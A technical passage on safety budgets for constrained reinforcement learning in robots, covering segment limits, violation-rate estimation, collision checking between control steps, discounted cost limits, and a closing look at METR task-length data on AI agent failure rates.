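A designer can also set the budget and the probability separately. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) gives each constraint its own cost budget d and its own permitted probability δ of exceeding that budget. A designer could tolerate brief contact with the margin but require, for example, that no more than 5% of episodes contain over 25 unsafe steps. Whether such a policy should take more risks depends on how much cost it has already incurred, so it needs information about the episode so far as well as the current state.

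### Training on segments shorter than a second

The formulas above use whole episodes, but training updates the policy several times within an episode. For squatting and crawling, Mestres and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated humanoids in parallel and updated the policy every 24 steps, or 0.48 seconds, so a 500-step episode spans about 21 updates. The interval was 32 steps, or 0.64 seconds, for walking and 24 steps for the drone, which is only 0.24 seconds at 100 Hz.

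An allowance subtracted at every step adjusts to this automatically, since a 24-step segment receives 24 allowances, but a limit on the episode's total does not. If the program compared a 24-step segment with the whole-episode limit of 0.1, it would allow about 21 times too many unsafe steps.

| Task | Steps per episode | Steps per segment | Correct limit per segment | Error from using the episode's limit |
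|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squatting and crawling | 500 | 24 | 0.0048 | 21 times too lax |
| Walking | 500 | 32 | 0.0064 | 16 times too lax |
| Drone | 1,000 | 24 | 0.0012 | 42 times too lax |

With this error, the squatting humanoid could average 2.1 unsafe steps per episode. The union bound would then limit the violation probability to at most 2.1, which is no restriction because probabilities never exceed 1.

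Even with the correct limit, the measured cost is noisy. The 4,096 squatting robots take 98,304 steps between updates, and the limit allows about 20 of those steps to be unsafe. A single robot that stays too low for a whole segment adds 24 unsafe steps. One long violation can therefore put the measured cost over the limit, while many updates have no violations and fall below it, even if the policy hardly changes.

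Short segments also make it harder to learn which action caused a violation, because the program adds up the cost after each action only until the segment ends. If a humanoid loses its balance and its base drops too low 0.7 seconds later, the two events fall in different segments, and the program doesn't count the violation against the action that caused the stumble. The drone's segments are even shorter, but its allowance depends on the predicted clearance over the next half second, which provides an earlier warning.

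The simulated robots carry on from one segment to the next, so the program eventually collects data from all parts of an episode. If every segment started from a reset, the program would record only the first 0.48 seconds of each squatting episode and could miss every violation that takes longer to develop. It would also record the drone's first hover target but never the change to the next one.

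### Estimating a rate when episodes end early

If a program ends each episode at the first violation, the expected cost equals the violation probability, so the union bound is exact no matter how long the violation would have lasted. But episodes then vary in length, and dividing the violation probability by the nominal 10 seconds underestimates the rate.

The correct estimate of the failure rate is the number of violations divided by the total time observed. The NIST handbook's section on the constant repair rate model gives the inverse, total test time divided by total failures. If the rate is constant, this is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed data most probable. That holds even when some tests stop before a failure, as an episode does when it reaches its time limit.

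At a constant rate, the mean observed time per episode is

(1 − exp(−λT))/λ = δ/λ.

For δ = 0.05 and a limit of 10 seconds, this is 9.75 seconds. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test episodes end in a violation, after 4.96 seconds on average, and the other 950 run for the full 10 seconds. The total time is 9,748 seconds, or 2.71 hours, so the rate is 50/2.71, or 18.5 violations per hour. Dividing by the nominal time gives 18.0. The difference is small here but grows quickly with δ.

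| Violation probability | Mean observed time | Rate from nominal time | Rate from observed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.75 seconds | 18.0 per hour | 18.5 per hour |
| 0.1 | 9.49 seconds | 36 per hour | 38 per hour |
| 0.5 | 7.21 seconds | 180 per hour | 250 per hour |
| 0.9 | 3.91 seconds | 324 per hour | 829 per hour |

Early in training, when most episodes fail, the nominal time can therefore make a policy look less than half as dangerous as it is.

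Leaving out the episodes without a violation causes a much larger error in the other direction, because those episodes contain most of the observed time. The 50 failed episodes lasted 4.96 seconds on average, and treating this as the mean time between violations gives 726 violations per hour, 39 times the true rate.

If episodes end at the first violation, the per-step allowance also limits the violation rate. An episode that ends early has a smaller total allowance, so violations divided by steps observed must not exceed δ/N. For the drone, this limit is 18.0 violations per hour, slightly stricter than the exact 18.5, and it again doesn't depend on the control frequency.

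NIST also provides factors for calculating confidence intervals. With 50 violations, the 90% confidence interval for the drone's rate is 14 to 23 per hour. The formula is exact when the test runs for a fixed time and every failed unit is replaced, as when simulated robots reset after a violation and keep running. It also assumes a constant rate, with no extra risk at each reset.

Targets this lenient are easy to test on real robots. At 18.5 violations per hour, the mean time between violations is 195 seconds. Showing with 95% confidence that a drone meets this target takes just under 10 minutes of flight without a violation, about three times the mean. Several drones can share the test, since NIST adds up the hours of all units. However, NIST warns that such short tests often fail equipment that is good enough. A drone with half the permitted rate would pass only 22% of the time. Allowing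 up to four violations makes good policies more likely to pass but extends the test to 30 minutes.

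## Collision checking: violations between control steps

The budgets so far assume that the program detects every violation. If it tests for collisions only at control steps, a robot can touch an obstacle and move away between two tests.

Suppose a robot arm brushes a shelf for 8 milliseconds. At 50 Hz, the collision checks are 20 milliseconds apart, so if the contact is equally likely to start at any moment, the program detects it 40% of the time. It detects the same contact 80% of the time at 100 Hz, and always at 125 Hz or above. The measured violation probability therefore doubles between 50 and 100 Hz, even though the arm moves in the same way. The average measured unsafe time doesn't change with the check rate. At 50 Hz, the contact adds an average of 0.4 unsafe steps of 20 milliseconds each, which equals the actual 8 milliseconds.

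### A drifting robot and a barrier

Brownian motion is a simple model of a robot that strays randomly from its path. Over any period, the robot's position changes by a normally distributed amount, independent of earlier changes, with a variance of σ² times the length of the period. After an episode of duration T, the standard deviation of the position is therefore σ√T. Suppose a barrier is 3σ√T from the start.

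The chance that the robot is beyond the barrier at the end of the episode is 0.00135. The chance that it crosses at any time is exactly twice that, or 0.0027, by the reflection principle. Once the robot reaches the barrier, it is equally likely to end up on either side, so each path that ends beyond the barrier has an equally likely counterpart that touches it and comes back. *Upper Bounds for Continuous-Time End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (Patil and Tanaka, 2022) uses this principle to calculate collision risks.

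A program that checks the position at intervals of Δt can miss a path that crosses the barrier and returns between checks. It detects about as many crossings as a continuous check would with the barrier 0.58σ√Δt further out. Shifting the barrier in this way is a common correction in finance, where some contracts depend on whether a price has crossed a set level at the close of any trading day. *Constant-Depth Quantum Barrier Option Pricing via a Static Bivariate Oracle Framework* (2026) credits the correction to Broadie, Glasserman and Kou and gives the constant as −ζ(1/2)/√(2π), or 0.5826, where ζ is the Riemann zeta function.

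With 500 checks, the correction moves the barrier from 3 to 3.026 standard deviations, and the program detects a crossing with probability 0.0025, or 92% of the true value. With ten checks, the barrier moves to 3.184 and the corrected probability is 0.0015. This is somewhat too low because the correction is accurate only for many checks. Computing the probability directly for ten checks gives 0.0017, or 62% of the true value.

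Checking more often helps only slowly, because the shift shrinks with the square root of the frequency. Missing no more than 1% of crossings takes about 36,000 checks, or 3,600 per second in a 10-second episode. It is cheaper to move the barrier inwards by the same distance and keep the checks as they are. Gobet and Menozzi (2007), in *Stopped diffusion processes*, do this for simulations in several dimensions, including ones with moving boundaries. If the robot's position has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres at the end of the episode, the shift is 2.6 millimetres for 500 checks and 1.8 centimetres for ten. (With ten checks this overcorrects a little, which is at least the safe direction.)

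The shift assumes that the robot jitters at every time scale, like Brownian motion. A heavy robot moves more smoothly, and how many contacts the checks miss depends mainly on the robot's speed and the size of the obstacle. At 2 metres per second, a robot checked at 50 Hz travels 4 centimetres between checks, which is enough to clip a corner without being detected.

### Adding up the chances at each check

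Robot path-planning software often adds up the chances of a collision at each check. By the union bound, this sum is never lower than the chance of a collision at one or more checks, but it can be far higher, as in the example of the drifting robot.

| Checks per episode | Probability of detecting a crossing | Sum of the separate chances |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0017 | 0.0028 |
| 500 | 0.0025 | 0.10 |
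| 5,000 | 0.0026 | 1.02 |

The sum grows because neighbouring checks are strongly correlated. A robot beyond the barrier at one check is probably still there at the next, so the sum counts the same crossing repeatedly. The sum is the expected number of checks at which the robot is beyond the barrier, which makes it a dwell cost. With 500 checks, an episode with a detected crossing has 41 such checks on average. A robot that drifted like this would reach the humanoid's limit of 0.1 unsafe steps while crossing the barrier in only 0.27% of episodes, far below the target of 10%.

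With ten checks, the sum is close to the true crossing probability of 0.0027 only because the crossings missed between checks happen to cancel those counted twice. Someone who tested the method only at that frequency would think it was accurate.

### How large the errors are in motion planning

*Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Janson, Schmerling and Pavone, 2015) identifies both errors and shows why choosing a better checking frequency can't remove them. Adding waypoints (the points along the path where the planner checks for collisions) reduces the number of missed collisions but worsens the double counting, and the summed probability grows without limit. Some planners instead treat the waypoints as independent and multiply the chances of being safe at each one, which makes their estimate of the collision probability approach 1. Either way,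 a planner with enough waypoints rejects every path, however safe.

Janson and colleagues had their planner look for paths with a 1% chance of collision. In a simple two-dimensional task with about 100 waypoints, the paths it found had a true collision probability of 1.01%. Adding the collision probabilities at each waypoint gave an estimate of 22.67%, and an estimate based on multiplying the chances of avoiding collision at each waypoint gave 20.35%. A more careful method, which calculates the chance of collision at each waypoint given that the earlier ones were safe, gave 2.04%. That method can also underestimate the risk. In a three-dimensional task, it gave 0.59% when the true figure was 0.66%.

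Janson and colleagues instead simulate the robot following the path many times and count the runs with a collision. Each run can check for collisions as finely as the designer likes, and a run with a long collision still counts once. Collisions are rare, so estimating a probability of 1% to within about a tenth of its value takes some 10,000 ordinary runs. To need fewer, they shift the random disturbances towards the obstacles, which makes collisions common, and weight each run to correct for the shift. They also use the sum over waypoints, which is quick to compute, to reduce the noise in the estimate. This works because the sum, although a poor estimate itself, tends to be high when the true probability is high. The planner then enlarges or shrinks the obstacles until the estimated probability matches the target. This took between 1,700 and 3,000 simulated runs per planning problem on average.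 *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning* (2016) applies the same kind of weighted sampling to more general motion, and estimates a collision probability of 0.4% for a 13-second path in under 2 seconds.

Overestimating a probability twentyfold may lengthen a path only slightly. Janson and colleagues point out that the normal distribution falls off so quickly that slightly more clearance makes a path far safer. In the drifting example with 500 checks, the barrier would have to be about 3.9 standard deviations away, instead of 3, to bring the sum down to 0.0027. That is a small detour in open space, but the same margin can close off a narrow corridor.

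Frey, Steiner and How (2020), in *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling*, avoid most of the double counting without simulating thousands of runs. For each interval between checks, they calculate the chance that the robot starts the interval safe and collides before it ends. The total therefore includes collisions between checks and counts a collision that lasts ten intervals only once.

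The test used a simulated car in randomly generated environments, with 1,000 simulated runs per path as the reference. On 100 paths planned without regard to random disturbances, the car collided in 26% of runs on average. The sum over checks had a median relative error of 948% and averaged 3.2, although a probability can't exceed 1. The interval method had a median error of 32%. On 50 paths planned to keep the risk below 10%, the median errors were 1,162% for the sum and 41% for the interval method. The interval method took about 0.3 seconds, compared with 39 seconds for the simulations. It isn't a strict upper bound in practice, since it underestimated the reference by more than 5% on 8% of the first set of paths and 14% of the second.

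Frey and colleagues acknowledge that their total may also grow without limit as the intervals shrink. For the drifting robot with 500 intervals, the total is 0.015, more than five times the true value, because Brownian motion tends to recross a barrier many times after reaching it. Their car has inertia, so it cannot reverse direction as abruptly.

Another approach, Hunter's bound, keeps the sum but subtracts the chance that the robot is in collision at both checks in each linked pair, usually neighbours. Over 100 paths in Patil and Tanaka's *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021), this reduced the mean absolute error from 40.6% to 8.6%. For the drifting robot with 500 checks, it lowers the sum from 0.10 to 0.0075. That is still three times the probability of detecting a crossing, but the error grows far more slowly with the number of checks than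 it does for the plain sum. Hunter's bound alone does not cover collisions between checks, so the paper combines it with the reflection principle, which gives the chance of touching an obstacle during each segment of the path.

### Continuous-time limits since 2025

Most recent work starts from a limit that applies at every moment. In *Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning*, Mazouz, Ho and colleagues (2026) consider a robot that receives sensor readings only occasionally. Its uncertainty about its own position grows between readings, so a path that looks safe at each reading may be unsafe in between. They generated 100 plans for each of four maps and simulated them with random disturbances. In the map with the narrowest passages, the robot reached its goal without a collision 6% of the time with planners that checked the path only at the readings, and 95% of the time with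 planners that also checked between them.

Missed checks may not account for the whole difference, since the two planners also model the robot's motion differently. The 10% limit in these experiments applies to each instant separately, so it does not determine δ. The check between readings also uses a grid, though a finer one, so it still has some error, but the designer can make that error as small as they want.

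A limit on the whole episode needs a different method. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) deals with treatments in which doctors can intervene only a few times and the patient's condition changes in between. It calculates how far the condition could move before the next decision, except with some small probability, and requires at least that much margin at the start of each interval. It then adds up these small probabilities across all intervals. The sum grows with the number of decisions but not with the number of checks within an interval. However, the margin has to cover nearly the worst movement in every interval.

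Adding up risk over steps works less well for systems that make many decisions. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (2025) notes that the resulting safety margin becomes conservative over long horizons and that the method doesn't carry over to continuous time. *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) constrains the continuous-time failure probability directly and demonstrates this on a simulated car. Its controller took 0.48 seconds on average to compute each action, so it could act only about twice a second in real time.

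Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, train several agents that act at irregular intervals. Their constraint applies to the worst moment of a run instead of a sum over steps, so extra checks can reveal a missed violation but can't count the same violation twice. Unlike a budget, the constraint permits no violations.

In an ordinary simulator, a simpler remedy is to test for contact at every physics step and record whether any occurred during the control step. Safety Gym's code, for example, runs ten physics steps per control step. At a physics step of 2 milliseconds, a 10-second episode has 5,000 tests, enough to detect 97% of the drifting robot's crossings.

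### When the agent also acts more often

Checking more often leaves the robot's motion unchanged, but letting the agent act more often changes it. An agent that acts 20 times a second may take up to 50 milliseconds to respond to something new, compared with 20 milliseconds at 50 Hz. Suppose the robot's drift has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and the slower response leaves it 1 centimetre less room. The barrier is then effectively 2.9 standard deviations away, and the true crossing probability rises from 0.0027 to 0.0037. If the program checks only when the agent acts, the measured probability rises only from 0.0025 to 0.0033, because the checks miss some of the additional crossings.

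A higher control frequency can make learning harder, so it is not always safer. In *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods*, Park, Kim and Kim (2021) studied the family of algorithms that includes PPO, the basis of the humanoid's training. They proved that in a random environment, the variance of the basic estimate that guides each policy change is at least proportional to 1/Δt, so doubling the control frequency doubles this minimum. Standard techniques reduce the variance, but Park et al. expect the problem to remain.

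Raising the control frequency also weakens exploration. The agent explores by adding random variations to its actions, and at high frequencies these largely cancel out. If the random part sets a robot's velocity, the distance it strays in a given time is inversely proportional to the square root of the frequency, so going from 50 to 500 Hz cuts that distance by a factor of about three. The robot may then have fewer accidental collisions during training without having learned to avoid them. A change of this size is realistic, since *ACERAC* (Łyskawa and Wawrzyński, 2021) gives the usual control frequency as 20 to 60 Hz for benchmark tasks and 200 to 500 Hz for real robots.

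Some agents avoid these problems by holding an action for several steps, but they cannot respond to a surprise until the hold ends. Park and colleagues let the agent hold its action only while the state stays within a region that the policy chooses. *TARC* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy choose how long to hold each action. A four-legged robot using this method acted 16.7 times a second while standing still and up to 50 times a second when someone pushed it.

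In simulation, the adaptive policy earned about as much reward as one that always acted at 50 Hz, while acting less than half as often on average. Sukhija and colleagues also trained policies at a fixed 20 Hz, close to the adaptive policy's average. Over five training runs, the average reward ranged from 21.5 to 31.7 at 20 Hz and from 29.7 to 30.6 with adaptive timing. At a fixed low frequency, one training run can therefore turn out much worse than another, so a violation rate from a single run may also be misleading. The results don't show which policy was safer, because they measure reward rather than violations.

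Adaptive timing also makes the total cost depend on how often the policy acts, if the program records a cost only when the policy chooses an action. An unsafe second then adds about 17 to the total while the robot is steady and 50 while it is recovering from a push. Recording the cost at a fixed rate avoids this.

A designer can separate the effect of checking frequency from that of control frequency by changing one at a time. Running the same 50 Hz policy with collision checks at 50 Hz and then at 500 Hz shows how many violations the slower checks miss. The barrier correction can estimate this number if the motion is close to Brownian. Training several policies at 50 Hz and several at 100 Hz, then checking them all at 500 Hz, shows how much the true violation rate changes with control frequency. No formula predicts this change, because it depends on what the agent learns, so the rate has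 to be measured again at each new control frequency.

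## Feasible Actor-Critic and CVPO: budgets for discounted costs

The budgets so far give a violation the same weight no matter when it happens in an episode. Many algorithms instead learn a discounted cost. They multiply the cost at the first step by 1, at the second by γ, at the third by γ², and so on. The discount factor γ is a little below 1, often 0.99. Later costs have less effect on the total, which makes it easier to estimate. The total is also smaller, so the ordinary episode budget is too high a limit for these algorithms.

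### From an episode budget to a discounted limit

Suppose the budget is d for an episode of N steps and the cost is spread evenly, so each step has an expected cost of at most d/N. The discounted total is then at most d/N times the sum 1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴺ⁻¹. Multiplying this sum by 1 − γ cancels everything except 1 − γᴺ, so

discounted limit = (d/N) × (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ).

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan et al., 2021) uses this formula to train robots in Safety Gym. It allows 10% of the steps in a 1,000-step episode to be unsafe, which gives a discounted limit of 10 at γ = 0.99.

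With the same γ, the usual benchmark budget of 25 over 1,000 steps becomes 2.5, and 25 over 200 steps becomes 10.8. Ma and colleagues leave out γᴺ when N is large. This makes almost no difference for 1,000 steps, but for 200 steps it gives a limit of 12.5, which is 15% too high.

If the designer enters 25 without converting it, the agent can be unsafe in 250 of the 1,000 steps. A limit of 100 or more would have no effect, because the discounted cost stays below 100 even if every step has a cost of 1.

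For an hourly target with an event cost, d is λT, so d/N is λ/f. At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100 steps, or 2 seconds at 50 Hz, which is roughly the algorithm's horizon. If the episode is much longer than that, the discounted limit is the hazard rate times the horizon and does not depend on the episode's duration. A target of 10⁻⁷ per hour gives a discounted limit of 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹.

### CVPO and fixed episode lengths

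*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduces the CVPO algorithm and uses the same conversion, again assuming that a violation is equally likely at every step. CVPO is off-policy, so it also learns from experience collected by earlier versions of the policy. It trains a critic, a network that estimates the discounted future cost of an action in a given state, and compares the estimate with the converted limit.

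The developers let episodes end only at the step limit, so every episode had the same number of steps. According to the notes published with the code, reproduced by ecosyste.ms (2022), they did this because the converted cost limit depends on N, and they expected varying lengths to make the critic's estimates and the episode cost unstable. With a cost limit of 2.5, calculated for 1,000 steps, a robot that falls over after 100 steps can be unsafe 3.9% of the time instead of 2.5%.

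They also made each simulation step longer, partly for the same reason and partly to save computing time, since the agent could then finish its task in fewer steps. The budget has to shrink in proportion to the number of steps, as it does with the longer steps in the benchmark tasks. If 200 steps cover the time that 1,000 did before, the budget falls from 25 to 5, which gives a discounted limit of 2.2.

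The CVPO experiments report undiscounted episode costs, so they give some evidence of whether the conversion works. After training converged, at least three quarters of CVPO's measured costs were below the limit. The off-policy baselines used the same converted limit but met the budget less reliably than the on-policy ones, so a correct conversion is not enough to ensure that an algorithm stays within budget. The tasks probably suit the even-cost assumption fairly well, because the robots meet obstacles or boundaries throughout the episode.

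CVPO's developers no longer maintain its code and direct users to a newer library, FSRL. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes FSRL as including CVPO's method and defines the budget as a limit on undiscounted episode cost. Users would naturally enter that number, but a discounted critic needs it converted. A user can test whether any such library converts the budget by setting it to 200 for 1,000-step episodes at γ = 0.99. If the penalty weight stays at zero while the agent is unsafe in half of its steps, the library isn't converting the budget.

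Mestres and colleagues use another form of the conversion for their humanoid and drone. They subtract the allowance δ/N from the cost at each step before discounting, which is the same as limiting the discounted number of unsafe steps to (δ/N)(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ).

### When violations come early or late

At γ = 0.99, a violation at step 900 has a weight of only 0.00012. The table shows how the discounted cost of 25 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode depends on when they happen. The converted limit is 2.5.

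| Timing of the 25 unsafe steps | Discounted cost |
|---|---|
| At the start | 22.2 |
| From step 100 | 8.1 |
| From step 250 | 1.8 |
| From step 500 | 0.15 |
| At the end | 0.0012 |
| Spread evenly | 2.5 |

A policy that is safe until step 367 and unsafe from then on also meets the limit, even though it has 633 unsafe steps instead of 25. A policy whose only unsafe steps are the first three exceeds it.

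The conversion is accurate when the hazard rate is constant, because events are then spread evenly over time. If episodes end at the first violation, violations become rarer over time because fewer episodes are still running, but the conversion is still nearly right. With a violation probability of 0.1 over 1,000 steps, the limit is about 4% too strict.

The errors are larger when the danger changes during the episode. A robot that starts in an empty part of the room, or whose position estimate slowly drifts, will have most of its violations late, when discounting gives them too little weight. If each episode instead starts with a fixed risk, the discounted cost overstates that risk tenfold, because an event at the first step has a weight of 1 and the average weight over 1,000 steps is 0.1.

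### Applying the limit to later states

The 633-step loophole exists only if the program measures discounted cost from the start of the episode. Measured from step 899, a violation at step 900 has a weight of 0.99. The effect of the 2.5 limit therefore depends heavily on which states it applies to. The table gives the longest run of unsafe steps a policy could have in every 1,000-step episode if all its other steps were safe.

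| Discounted future cost must be at most 2.5 | Longest run at the start | Longest run at the end |
|---|---|---|
| From the first step | 2 | 633 |
| On average over all steps | 79 | 25 |
| From every step separately | 2 | 2 |

Averaging over all steps makes early violations count less, because few steps come before them. Algorithms that draw states at random from stored experience take roughly this average, though the stored states also come from older policies.

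Applying the limit at every step restores most of the original budget. Let vₖ be the expected discounted cost from step k onwards, with the first step numbered 0. The expected cost of step k alone is vₖ − γvₖ₊₁. Adding this up over the episode gives

expected total cost = v₀ + (1 − γ)(v₁ + v₂ + … + v_{N−1}).

If no v exceeds 2.5, the total is at most 2.5 × (1 + 0.01 × 999), or about 27.5, regardless of when the violations happen. This is only about 10% above the intended 25.

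Feasible Actor-Critic applies its limit to individual states in this way. From some states, no policy can meet a useful limit, as in the braking episodes where a crash is unavoidable. With a single penalty weight, these states raise the penalty in all the others too. Ma and colleagues train a second network that gives each state its own weight. The weight keeps growing in states where no policy can meet the limit, so it also identifies those states.

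They tested the method on two Safety Gym tasks against three algorithms that limit only the average cost. In the button task, 3 of 100 test episodes had more than 10% unsafe steps, compared with 52 to 73 for the other algorithms. In the goal task, 8 episodes exceeded 10%, compared with 47 to 77 for the others. Part of the improvement comes from being more cautious overall, since the new method's average share of unsafe steps was about 6%, well below the permitted 10%. It also earned less reward, most clearly in the goal task, where it scored 7.5 and the others scored 11.0 to 18.6. These results don't give the probability of any violation in an episode, because an episode with 99 unsafe steps still counted as acceptable.

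### How discounting weakens a probability guarantee

Without discounting, the allowance of δ/N per step guarantees a violation probability of at most δ. Mestres and colleagues also calculate what remains of this guarantee when γ is below 1. The smallest weight in the episode is γᴺ⁻¹, at the last step. The expected number of unsafe steps is therefore at most the discounted number divided by γᴺ⁻¹. Since the discounted number is at most (δ/N)(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ), the violation probability is at most δκ(γ), where

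κ(γ) = (1 − γᴺ)/(N(1 − γ)γᴺ⁻¹).

Both robots' policies were trained with γ = 0.99. Dividing the allowance by κ(γ) would restore the guarantee.

| | Humanoid | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 500 | 1,000 |
| Requested violation probability | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| κ(0.99) | 30 | 2,293 |
| Guaranteed upper bound, δκ | 3.0 | 115 |
| Allowance per step | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Tightened allowance per step | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

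Both bounds exceed 1, so they guarantee nothing. With the plain version of the cost, a tighter proof would not help, because the discounted constraint allows a violation probability of 100%. A humanoid that was unsafe in the last two steps of every episode would meet the constraint, and so would a drone that was unsafe for the last 0.76 seconds of every flight.

The tightened allowances are hardly usable, since the drone could average only one unsafe step in about 46,000 episodes, or 127 hours of flight. Raising γ is another option, but keeping κ near 1.1 requires a γ of about 0.9996 for the humanoid and 0.9998 for the drone. Mestres and colleagues found that a γ below 1, together with their smoothed cost, worked better in practice than no discounting.

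They state that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed. This is probably partly because the program estimates the constraint by averaging the discounted cost from each step to the end of its 24- or 32-step training segment. Discounting is mild over so few steps, and segments begin at many different points in an episode, so an unsafe step near the end of a flight counts about as much as one in the middle. This mostly removes the late-failure loophole. The proof doesn't cover this procedure, so the evidence for it is the measured violation rate.

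### Rescaling γ with the control frequency

A discount factor applies per step, so its look-ahead in seconds depends on the control frequency. At γ = 0.99, the look-ahead is 2 seconds for the humanoid at 50 Hz and 1 second for the drone at 100 Hz. Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) also used 0.99 in *Constraints as Rewards* to teach a six-wheeled robot with telescopic legs to stand up. That robot runs at 10 Hz, so its look-ahead was 10 seconds.

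To keep the same look-ahead at a new frequency, the designer needs

new γ = old γ raised to the power (old frequency/new frequency).

Rescaling γ from 50 to 100 Hz means taking its square root, which changes 0.99 to 0.995. If the humanoid's base drops too low 0.7 seconds after a stumble, the drop has a weight of 0.70 at 50 Hz in the evaluation of the action that caused the stumble. At 100 Hz, the weight falls to 0.49 if γ stays at 0.99 but remains at 0.70 with the rescaled γ.

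The discounted limit also depends on γ. The table uses 20-second episodes and two budgets. One allows the agent to be unsafe 2.5% of the time, and the other allows an average of one event per episode.

| Control frequency | γ | Look-ahead | Limit for the dwell cost | Limit for the event cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 Hz | 0.99 | 2 seconds | 2.5 | 0.10 |
| 100 Hz | 0.99 | 1 second | 2.5 | 0.05 |
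| 100 Hz | 0.995 | 2 seconds | 5.0 | 0.10 |

With the rescaled γ, the limits change with frequency just as undiscounted budgets do. If the designer leaves γ at 0.99, the dwell limit happens to stay correct, but an event limit of 0.10 allows twice the intended event rate.

### Alternatives to a discounted limit

The simplest alternative is to leave the cost undiscounted. The episode budget then needs no conversion, and the algorithm can still discount the reward, since Feasible Actor-Critic and many other methods have separate discount factors for reward and cost. But the expected future cost then depends on how many steps remain, so the critic needs the time as an input. Its estimates also become noisier because they include every chance event until the end of the episode. A compromise is to judge actions with the discounted critic but adjust the penalty weight by comparing the undiscounted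 cost of recent episodes with d. The CVPO paper mentions a similar idea, updating the weight from the current policy's measured costs, and notes that some studies suggest it is more stable, though it had not been tried with CVPO.

The designer can also limit the average cost per step, as Mestres and colleagues did when they ran PPO-Lagrangian. Multiplying this average by f gives the cost per second, so the designer can convert an hourly target for events directly, without N or γ. This seems best for a robot that runs continuously. The drawback, as with emergency braking, is that an agent can lower its average by waiting somewhere safe.

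A third approach, state augmentation, adds information about past costs to the agent's state, such as how much of the budget is left. An agent with 3 of its 25 unsafe steps remaining can then behave more cautiously than one with 20. The designer can also require every episode to stay within the budget, instead of only the average across episodes. This works for a budget of 25 steps, but with a budget of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ events it would forbid violations altogether, because a single event exceeds the budget.

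Extra information in the state can also make a probability limit exact despite discounting. Ishihara and colleagues show that if a constraint applies at only one fixed step, the discount factor multiplies both the probability and its limit, and so cancels. (Their "episode probability constraint" limits a discounted share of steps, so it doesn't limit the chance of at least one violation.) A designer could therefore add a flag to the state that switches on at the first violation and stays on, and require the flag to be on at the final step in at most a fraction δ of episodes.

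Such a late signal is hard to learn from. At γ = 0.99, a cost at the last of 1,000 steps is multiplied by 0.00004, so the penalty weight would have to become very large before the flag affected early actions. Ishihara and colleagues constrained only the final angle of a simulated pendulum. PPO-Lagrangian failed to learn the task, while two off-policy algorithms succeeded.

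## AI agents on long tasks: whether a constant rate carries over to longer episodes

Robots often train in episodes of 10 or 20 seconds but may work for hours without a reset. Converting a violation probability from short episodes into an hourly rate assumes the hazard rate stays constant as a run gets longer. AI agents that write software offer a test of this assumption, because researchers have measured how often they succeed at tasks of very different lengths.

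A failure in these data means that the agent did not complete its task, not that it caused an accident. The length of a task is the time a human expert needs for it, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The rates are therefore failures per hour of human work and cannot be compared with a PFH. They can still show how the chance of failure grows with task length.

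### Ord's constant-rate model

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines an AI model's 50% time horizon as the time humans take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The paper is from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Most of the paper's 170 tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) argues that a constant hazard rate explains the results. If failing any one of a task's many steps fails the whole task, the chance of success falls exponentially with the task's length. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work then has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 50% horizon is a half-life, and the constant-rate formula gives the horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8/ln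 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the original data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. If the failure rate is constant, this implies 0.70 failures per hour of human work and 99% success only on tasks of up to 51 seconds.

Its 80% horizon was 15 minutes, or 0.25 of the 50% horizon, which Ord considers close enough to 0.32 given the noise. Ord judged the overall fit by eye. The exponential curve, which has one adjustable parameter, fitted some AI models better and others worse than METR's S-shaped log-logistic curve, which has two. METR also found that the 50% and 80% horizons both doubled about every seven months. This is weak evidence for a constant rate, because it could be explained by a failure rate that halves every seven months or by any curve that keeps its shape while stretching to longer times.

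Humans did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate implies. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which should mean 6% on 12-hour tasks, but their success rate there was still above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the human curve combines people of different abilities.

### Fits that let the rate change

The Weibull model, a standard tool in reliability engineering, lets the hazard rate change over time. The accumulated hazard grows as time to the power k:

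H(t) = (t/s)ᵏ,

where s sets the time scale. The chance of success is exp(−H), as before. The rate is constant if k = 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1.

In *Peto's Paradox and the Future of AI Agents*, Hamilton (2026) fitted this model to METR's data and found k below 1 for every AI model. k was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models and 0.37 for humans. The human value agrees with Ord's observation, since the model with k = 0.37 and 50% success at 1.5 hours gives 22% success at 12 hours. Ord gave up the constant rate because of these results in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), which puts k at about 0.6 for most AI agents.

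The table shows how much k matters away from the 50% horizon.

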